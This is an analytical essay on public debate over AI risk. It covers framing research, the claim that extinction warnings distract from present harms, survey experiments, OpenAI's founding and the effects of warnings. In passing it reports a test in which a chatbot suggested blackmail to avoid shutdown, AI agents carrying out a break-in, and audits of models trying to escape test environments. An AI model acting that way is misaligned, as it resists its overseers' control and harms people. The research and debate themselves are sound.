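Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" misleads people. She says in Cosmic Log's *How to hold the line against AI hype* (2025) that it "sells the tech as more than it is". If a company uses the term for a program that transcribes speech, people may assume that the program can do much more than transcribe.

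Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the term used for a system affects how people see it. In their first experiment, 397 adults, mostly British, each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", with no description of the system. They then rated how far they agreed with statements about it, such as that it "has intentions" or "has great potential in terms of what it can be used for".

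People thought "artificial intelligence" was more capable than an "algorithm", though less familiar. They thought a "computer program" was about as capable as AI, but easier for humans to control and less like a person. The choice of term accounted for 18% of the variation in how capable people thought the system was, and 14% in how humanlike it seemed.

The participants also compared the system with humans on 13 tasks, including predicting the weather, reading X-rays and judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these comparisons. The researchers suggest that once people had to compare a machine with a human, they may have thought of every term as simply "not a human".

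In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, Chris works in a call centre, where a system rates his performance from the content and tone of his calls. In the other, he works in a factory, where a system decides which machine part he should check. Within each version, the text differed only in whether the decision came from an "algorithm", a "computer program", "artificial intelligence", one of three other kinds of system, or a human manager.

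Across the two stories, people considered the decision fairer, and trusted it more, when it came from an "algorithm" than when it came from "artificial intelligence". There was no such overall difference between "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The term had no effect on answers to a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just. In the call centre story, people trusted the system less than a human manager, whatever the system was called.

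These results support only part of Bender's view. Calling a program AI seems to make people think it can do more, but it also makes them trust it less. If companies use the word to win people's confidence, it may have the opposite effect when the program is judging an employee.

The experiments predate ChatGPT, and their groups were small, with about 40 people per term in the first and about 44 per version of the story in the second. The researchers also didn't ask why people trusted "artificial intelligence" less, so participants might have been thinking of science fiction or of news about biased software. But if the term still has these effects, a poll about the risks of "AI" will mix up opinions about call-centre software with opinions about superintelligence, and a warning about one could change what people think of the other.

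### The case that talk of extinction is a distraction

The distraction argument became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Three days later, Timnit Gebru, Bender and their co-authors answered it in a statement published by DAIR (2023), which Gebru founded after losing her job at Google. They wrote that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" from AI systems, and listed the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, the spread of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power.

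They also objected to talk of "powerful digital minds", which they believed makes people trust a chatbot's answers too much and blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it. This claim is more specific than the general one about distraction. If a newspaper reports that "the AI" cut someone's benefits, readers may not ask which official bought the program or who decided not to check its results.

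Hanna and Bender give more examples in their Scientific American article, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta spent nearly a week in jail after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him as a purse thief, according to The Boston Globe's *AI's future worries us. So does AI's present* (2023). The theft took place in a state he had never visited.

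General intelligence may draw more attention than algorithms already in use because it makes for vivid stories, while a miscalculated benefit payment is much harder to turn into a film. One person interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, two prominent writers on superintelligence, contain wonderful stories that make the subject easy to talk about. The interviewee doubted that the easiest risk to talk about is necessarily the greatest.

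The critics also say the distraction suits AI companies. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says that executives such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei describe their products as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", while lobbying to police themselves. She calls this regulatory capture, which means that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. If a company's chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, a court can apply existing law on negligence or faulty products. If everyone agrees that AI is an unprecedented danger that needs new institutions, the company may be able to argue that existing law doesn't fit, and help design its replacement. (Critics also say that warnings of extinction advertise AI companies' products.)

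A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called for an end to talk of "tomorrow’s AI doomsday". Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, said in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* that such talk distracts regulators as well as the public. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords did not rule out catastrophe, but thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The paper adds that framing the debate as a choice between future extinction and present harm still leaves out much of the harm AI could do to people in poorer countries.

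The complaint grew louder in the autumn of 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for accepting such claims because they come from people who build the technology. When the Nobel prize-winning AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a greater than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in the article that if we build regulation around a "future fantasy", we lose sight of "where the real power lies".

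Much of the argument depends on whether the danger is a fantasy. Any time spent on a fantasy is wasted, even if nobody neglects present harms as a result, but a real chance of extinction could justify spending a lot of time on it even if other causes get less attention. Hanna and Bender dismiss the possibility partly because they see language models as enormous Magic 8 Balls that can't reason. That description was contentious when they wrote it, and it is hard to defend after a group of AI agents planned and carried out a break-in. But present harms would deserve attention even if Hanna and Bender were wrong about what the models can do.

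### The opposite complaint

Some people who fear superintelligence think the public hears too much about bias and too little about losing control. The Boston Globe reports that when CNN asked Hinton in 2023 why he had not spoken up for Gebru when Google fired her, he replied that her concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than us and taking over. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that arguments about smaller, present-day problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

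Most remedies for biased software depend on people being able to inspect a system, find the fault and correct it. An official can overrule a benefits score, and engineers can retrain the program on better data. These remedies don't prepare anyone for a system that resists correction. A company could also meet every rule on discrimination and still build something it can't control. Customers may assume that a polite, unbiased chatbot is safe in every other way.

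Delay also has different consequences for the two problems. A legislature that regulates benefits software five years late lets people suffer in the meantime, but can still fix the software. People who expect superintelligence soon think the same delay could be fatal. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in late 2026 Hinton gave Congress "maybe a year" to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that reining in the leading AI companies and banning superintelligence must be Congress's "top priority".

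Some writers on existential risk also complain that disputes over bias and offensive chatbots made "AI safety" a partisan phrase in Washington, so some officials stop listening before anyone can explain the argument about keeping control of AI.

Each side believes the other gets more attention, and each could be right about a different place or time. An official in 2022 was much more likely to hear about biased hiring software than about extinction, while someone watching the BBC in September 2026 might have heard more about extinction. Neither side has shown that attention to the other's concern reduces attention to its own.

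### Three experiments on distraction

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), of the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

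The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant wouldn't affect the results.

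Participants then rated existential and immediate risks. In the first experiment, they were asked only whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third.

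The table gives the difference between people who read about existential threats and people who read nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
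| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about three false positives on average.

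Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it. Six of the seven estimates for present harms, in the table's last four rows, also rose, though only one of these increases remained statistically significant after the correction. If reading about extinction had distracted people from present harms, these ratings should have fallen. One plausible explanation for the increases is that frightening news about AI makes people warier of it in general.

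The exception came in the second experiment, where people's ratings of how significant the impact of immediate risks would be fell by 0.42 points. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05. It could be a contrast effect, because a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

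The third experiment did not repeat the fall. It found a rise of 0.11 with a p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% range from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as the second experiment's 0.42 is therefore very unlikely among those participants. Chance would not easily explain the gap between the two results, but two differences in design might. Half of the second sample was British, and its members rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk, while participants in the third experiment rated all of them. If the two estimates are about equally precise, their average is a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, give or take 0.2. Any effect is therefore probably small, and there may be none.

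Participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely, but rated the impact of the two roughly equal. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Fabrizio Gilardi says that people "are much more worried" about present risks. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because none of the three main measures covers worry. Someone can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it more than about misinformation.

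Some participants in the experiments read only about immediate dangers, so their responses could also be used to test the opposite complaint, that talk of bias crowds out talk of extinction. The article gives no estimate of whether this reading made them less concerned about extinction, but the researchers have published their data, so others could check.

### What the experiments couldn't measure

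Participants answered the questions right after reading five headlines. Someone who sees alarming stories about superintelligence every week for three years might react differently, perhaps by losing interest in AI altogether.

A more basic problem is that the questionnaire named the present harms, so the experiments don't show whether people would have thought of them on their own. To find out, researchers could have participants read about extinction, then ask them in an open question what concerns them about AI, and count how many mention bias, surveillance or jobs.

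People can also give every risk a high rating, even though their attention is limited. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks and to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. These tasks are closer to the choices critics have in mind, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

The critics were also talking about institutions. Legislators have limited time for hearings, foundations have limited budgets, and editors have limited space on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether institutions are distracted. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. An agency could neglect benefits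 software because its only two AI experts are busy with superintelligence, even if every voter remained equally concerned about both.

### Legislators, funders and editors

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the institutional argument in steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first claim is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The next claim is that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

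The researchers, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, find most of this unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation. Executives in many industries have power over policy, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that exaggerated the dangers of its products would risk attracting more regulation. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

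The reply about tobacco is a good one, though an industry that expects regulation anyway might prefer rules about distant dangers to rules about its current products. The veto is weaker evidence, because legislators had already spent months on the bill when Newsom rejected it, and the critics say that time was lost.

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as the safety of the most powerful models, so officials could deal with both sets of concerns in one document. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held days after Biden signed the order, fits the critics' argument better. Three of its four discussions about risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international bodies were already working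 on those problems. Swoboda and colleagues expect international meetings to concentrate on global problems, much as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution.

The researchers also cite an analysis of search and funding data from late 2023. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about existential risk. When Google searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches about copyright fell by about the same amount. Most of the other estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. The analysis provides only weak evidence because its model can't separate one topic's influence on another from the effects of news events on both.

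The Ford Foundation increased its grants to two of the main organisations working on AI's present harms. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its grants to DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, but did not say over how many years.

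This makes it unlikely that warnings about extinction caused an immediate collapse in funding. But Ford and the other foundations had chosen to fund work on social justice, and were never likely to move their money to research on superintelligence. The two causes are more likely to compete for money from funders that might support either, such as government science agencies, and the analysis has no figures for them.

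Rising coverage of present harms can't by itself show whether fear of extinction distracts from them. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 stories about present harms and 250 about extinction in one year, and 1,500 and 1,000 the next. Coverage of present harms has grown by half, but its share has dropped from 80% to 60%, so the same figures can be used to argue for or against a distraction. The answer depends on how many stories about present harms would have appeared in the second year without the interest in extinction. If that number is 1,300, the interest increased coverage of present harms, and if it is 1,800, the interest reduced it.

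Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, publicly admitted in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought the argument was wrong about policy as well as individual opinion, because the two camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they were reluctant to work together.

His judgement came before the events of 2026, and the evidence since then is mostly anecdotal. Gebru believes the problem has got worse. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, a Bulgarian news report on her CNN interview, says she thinks hypothetical machines and rivalry with China now draw attention away from discrimination and opaque decisions. Ansari's call for Congress to put superintelligence first reflects the ranking Gebru objects to, but one member's statement doesn't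 show how Congress spends its time. A researcher could test the claim by counting hearings, bills and enforcement actions on each subject before and after surges in coverage of extinction, such as those of spring 2023 and September 2026.

### Where the two concerns meet and where they compete

The two camps agree on some points despite their disagreements. In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors supported its proposal for systems to help people tell real pictures and text from synthetic ones. They also agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such important decisions about AI. DAIR wanted the law to require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, which would help people looking for dangerous abilities as well as those looking for bias.

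Research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence warning about extinction about six weeks earlier, wrote the article in The Boston Globe. They criticised Hinton's remark about Gebru and argued that both kinds of harm arise from the same incentive for companies to put their own interests ahead of everyone else's. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also connects the two, arguing that social and political harms from today's AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country flooded with misinformation may respond badly to a pandemic or a nuclear crisis.

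Independent audits could serve both purposes. An auditor with a legal right to examine a company's systems could check whether benefits software wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another, and whether a new model tries to escape its test environment. The tests would have little in common, but both would rely on the same right of access. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls the fear of superintelligence a fantasy, yet supports a similar arrangement in which independent experts would test and approve the more powerful systems.

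Liability is a less complete solution because it works only when there is someone to sue, someone left to bring the case and enough money to pay the damages. Those conditions can be met after a wrongful arrest and probably after a break-in by AI agents. Human extinction would leave no one to compensate, so people who fear it usually want rules that apply before a company trains or releases a system.

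The conflict is clearest when legislators decide which systems a law should cover. A law on catastrophic risk might apply only to the largest models and so exempt the benefits program, which could run on an ordinary office computer. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, arguing that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models. A law on discrimination in hiring and welfare, however, wouldn't apply to a model that a company had built but not yet used on anyone.

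The two camps can also disagree about how to spend a safety budget. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the distraction argument but accept that some trade-offs of this kind exist. Removing biased and abusive text from a model's training data may be worthwhile for someone concerned about discrimination, but on some views of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A company with ten engineers to assign, or a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry, has to choose between the two risks even if the public is equally worried about both.

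## The cases for and against warning the public

Campaigners who fear superintelligence hope a worried public will push legislators and companies to deal with it. Some of their critics share the fear but think earlier warnings helped start the race to build superintelligence.

### Why campaigners want the public involved

The Existential Risk Observatory has concentrated since 2021 on public debate, which it thought other groups neglected. Its director, Otto Barten, says low awareness is a major reason why bills such as California's SB 1047, which Gavin Newsom vetoed, don't become law. He asks why anyone would solve a problem they don't see.

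California's legislators passed SB 1047 in 2024, when awareness in the Observatory's American survey was only about 15%, which makes the bill an awkward example for those who want to warn the public. More public concern might have made the veto harder, but the bill got most of the way to becoming law without it. Public concern also helps only if voters ask for the right thing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least, while jobs and children mobilised them most.

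The Observatory also believes that people have a right to know. One reader of its 2023 media study didn't want to measure success by how many people had a new nightmare. The Observatory replied that nobody should decide for others what is good for them to know, and that people would be angry if someone had deliberately hidden climate change from them in the 1990s. This argument holds even if warnings achieve nothing, much as a patient may want to hear about an illness that doctors can't cure. But it supports only accurate warnings, because a campaigner who hides how much experts disagree is also deciding what others should know.

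Campaigners turned to the public partly because persuading experts had been slow. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Many of the people this attracted went to work in universities, think tanks and government, but others joined AI companies. Elon Musk testified that he explained his fears about AI to President Obama in 2015, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Joe Biden's executive order on AI came eight years later, though a public campaign in 2015 might have been no faster.

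The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed course for a similar reason. After two decades of technical research, it announced in January 2024 that this work was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would concentrate on policy and communication. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of the most powerful AI systems worldwide. That would require broad political support, so its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

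ControlAI, a British campaign group, pays popular video makers to warn their viewers about AI risk. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told a newspaper there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science series *SciShow* got 1.8 million.

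Those figures measure reach, and many viewers may not have been persuaded. Hank Green, who made the paid *SciShow* post, wants his audience to hear a range of views on AI. He told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

### Whether warnings attract builders

People who warn about superintelligence usually claim that such a machine would be immensely powerful and that building it could be a disaster. These warnings will lead some readers to try to build it themselves. Some of them will be more impressed by the power than by the danger. Others will accept both claims but conclude that someone is going to build it anyway and that it had better be them.

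People who make this argument usually point to OpenAI. In 2014, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a dense book arguing that advanced AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. It became a best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

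Early the next year, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. Like the Future of Life Institute, he thought such a machine could kill everyone without being evil.

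In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate AI. He wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. He also suggested that, beyond a certain point, developers should have to work on computers cut off from any network, and self-improving software should need human intervention before each new round. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March.

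By late May 2015, Altman was planning to build the technology himself. His emails to Musk were later made public, and a reader compiled them as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May, Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He therefore thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked what Musk thought of a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

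A month later, Altman proposed a laboratory whose mission would be "to create the first general AI", with safety as a "first-class requirement". He and Musk had also been discussing a letter calling for regulation, and Altman suggested releasing the letter after the laboratory was under way, because he thought more people would support it then. Musk agreed to all of this, and they announced OpenAI on 11 December.

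Within weeks, someone whose name is blacked out in the emails warned Musk that giving away AI research could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. In February 2016, Musk wrote that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. He told his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

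### What the record shows about cause

The emails are good evidence that OpenAI's founders took the danger seriously and that they founded a laboratory partly because of it. They are much weaker evidence that Bostrom's book led to the decision. In the published emails from 2015, neither man mentions the book, while Altman mentions Google in his first message. (These emails are only a selection, and the two men also talked in person.)

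Altman's interest may predate Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which appeared in mid-2014. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he recalled that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort. His first post also mentions his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, so Bostrom didn't introduce him to the subject.

Elon Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Musk told the jury that he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*. But he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, which gave him a reason to stress his concern for humanity. OpenAI's lawyer said that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his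 control and "occasionally yelled at people for not moving fast enough", according to *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026).

In February 2023, Altman posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduced the post, interpreted it as a reply to Yudkowsky's attacks on OpenAI. Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch ruined humanity's chances of survival, so Altman may have been partly teasing him.

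The claim about DeepMind has more support. The Spectator writer Sam Alton says in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, identifies the funder as the investor Peter Thiel and adds that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders. But she notes that Yudkowsky started out wanting to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, so some of his influence on AI builders may have come from his early enthusiasm rather than his warnings.

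Musk now thinks founding OpenAI backfired. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to offset Google's dominance, but that OpenAI, and then Anthropic's split from it, sped up the AI race. He has said he could either be sad about this or "join the club", and he runs a competing AI company.

Musk is probably right that OpenAI sped up AI development, since competitors rushed to respond when it released ChatGPT. It is harder to say what would have happened without OpenAI. Google already owned DeepMind and would have continued its research, perhaps more slowly and with less public attention. Even if OpenAI sped up AI by several years, only part of that is due to the warnings its founders had read. The same warnings also brought people into safety research, and that benefit has to be weighed against any harm from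 faster development.

The Observatory doubts that public communication can easily do irreversible harm, because a single book or article won't convince enough people. That argument applies to public opinion, but OpenAI's founding required convincing only a handful of people, including a billionaire. The risk therefore depends on who hears the warning. Most people who watch a ControlAI video can't start an AI laboratory, and by 2026 the companies that could afford one already knew, without reading Bostrom, that AGI might be powerful. Governments are a more plausible source of further acceleration, because an official who hears that superintelligence would give one country control of the world may want that country to be his own.

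### Whether warnings advertise the product

A company that calls its product dangerous is also claiming that it is powerful. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about how the media cover technology, describes the problem as "criti-hype", criticism that repeats a company's exaggerations. One of her examples in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* is Google's claim that one of its AI programs had learned Bengali without being trained on it. Bengali turned out to be in the training data. A critic who repeats the claim as a warning gives Google free publicity.

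OpenAI's early emails suggest that fear of AI in the wrong hands helped with recruitment. The founders initially offered researchers $175,000 a year, far less than some could get elsewhere, and presented the work as a mission to benefit humanity. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, he told Musk that the mission motivated the recruits. But the mission was not enough by itself, and Altman raised their pay by $100,000 each the day after the launch.

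It is less clear that warnings sell AI to customers. In the experiments by Langer and colleagues described earlier, people considered "artificial intelligence" more capable than an "algorithm" but trusted its decisions less. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump attack people who warn about extinction. It would be odd for companies to fund these attacks if they thought the warnings attracted customers.

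Warnings might still help companies in one market and hurt them in another. An investor who reads that a product could transform the world may want to buy shares, while a parent who reads the same article may keep the product away from her children. Sacks has his own reasons for blaming campaigners, and products can also become unpopular because they work badly or threaten people's jobs.

Some people who warn about AI have no commercial interest in doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its approach to safety, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he told the newspaper that many of them risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. Campaigners also rely on the companies for material. At an event in Berkeley for video makers, panellists recommended research papers as a source of ideas,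 including papers from the companies they wanted to regulate.

### Whether exaggeration costs credibility

In April 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, best known for criticising social media, released a YouTube talk called *The AI Dilemma*. They repeatedly cited a survey in which, they said, half of more than 700 leading researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. Harris used the figure again on television and in the *New York Times*.

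Weiss-Blatt checked the survey data behind the claim that half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from losing control of AI, and she calls the claim false. The research group AI Impacts had contacted people connected with two machine learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17%, responded. Only 162 answered the question about this risk, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that just 81 of those gave a chance of 10% or higher.

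Her correction is right, but the error is smaller than it looks. Eighty-one is half of 162. If AI Impacts chose at random who would see the question, half is a reasonable estimate for all 738 respondents, give or take about 8 percentage points. Pollsters routinely estimate a large group's opinions from a small random sample.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. AI Impacts must have contacted about 4,300 people (738/0.17), and 83% of them didn't answer. If all the nonrespondents would have given a chance below 10%, the true share giving at least 10% would be only 8.5% (0.17 × 0.5). If they would all have given at least 10%, it would be 91.5%. The true share is very unlikely to be at either extreme, but the survey can't show where it lies between them. The same group ran a larger survey later that year, with 2,778 researchers and also a low response rate. It found that between 38% and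 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

Weiss-Blatt also objects that organisations worried about existential risk funded AI Impacts, and compares its research to an anti-vaccine activist studying vaccine safety. Such funding is a good reason to check a result, and she could check this one because she had the anonymised answers.

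Even careful critics can be vague about what experts think. The Philadelphia Inquirer writes that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, but cites no survey. The claim doesn't necessarily contradict AI Impacts' results. The survey question set no time limit, so a researcher could put the chance of eventual extinction at 10% and still see no imminent danger.

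Exaggeration can make later warnings less convincing if it leads people to expect a warning whether or not the danger is real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. She also believes that a campaign group would warn her 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, a warning should raise her estimate to 25%, which is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3). If she catches the group exaggerating and revises the 30% figure to 80%, the same warning should raise her estimate only to about 11%.

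Video makers have a strong incentive to take this risk. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then got 10 million views. The new title was based on a detail he had found deep in the paper, but viewers who remember only the title may think that a chatbot tried to kill someone outside a test.

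Weiss-Blatt shows that a widely repeated statistic was misleading, but she doesn't measure how many people lost trust because of it. Some people probably never heard the correction. Participants in Engagious's focus groups saw some warnings about future AI as fearmongering, which suggests that distrust is an obstacle, but nobody asked them whether earlier exaggeration had caused their distrust.

### Distress and fatalism

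Warnings can also hurt people who believe them. Replying to the reader who worried about nightmares, the Observatory said it hadn't heard of anyone becoming very stressed by its information. The reply's author said that learning about the risk had sometimes distressed him but had also led him to meaningful work, and that he had never regretted it.

He is unusual because most people who hear the warning can't make a career of preventing the danger. People who were badly upset may also be less likely to write to the organisation that upset them. Still, most respondents to a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. A small number could nonetheless suffer a great deal, and the survey predates the most alarming news.

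Fatalism is a different problem because it can stop people from acting even if they feel calm. Most people in Cave and colleagues' British survey felt unable to influence AI, though this feeling was unrelated to the claims they had heard. David Kirby advises that films should frighten people and also show them a way out, which probably applies to campaigns too. The title of MIRI's book does this, since the word "if" implies that people could decide not to build superintelligence. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now campaigns on AI risk, starts conversations with strangers by saying, "I think we might all die." They usually ask him to explain, which at least gives him a chance to tell them what could be done.

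Powerful people who believe AI can't be stopped may respond by building it instead of despairing. Altman proposed a laboratory in the same email in which he concluded that AI couldn't be stopped. Musk gives much the same reason for running an AI company now. A campaign could therefore do more harm than good if it convinces wealthy people that superintelligence is dangerous but unavoidable.

Warnings could also lead to violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is weak evidence that the book caused the attack, because an angry person may look for books that justify his anger. But a warning can do harm even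 if it pushes only one reader in several million toward violence, just as a film can matter even if it changes very few viewers.

### Polarisation

Campaigners need support from both parties, because a law that only one supports may not survive the next election. They worry that people's opinions on AI risk could come to depend on which party they vote for, as many people's opinions on climate change do in the United States.

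The campaign has so far attracted an unusual mix of allies. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute says that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right and Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left are "fighting for the same thing". All four endorsed a shared statement of priorities for AI policy, including "Keeping Humans In Charge", along with other public figures, trade unions and a conservative think tank. The agreement may be shallow, since people can support those words because they worry about jobs or children, or distrust large companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that the new allies don't necessarily share the campaigners' most extreme fears.

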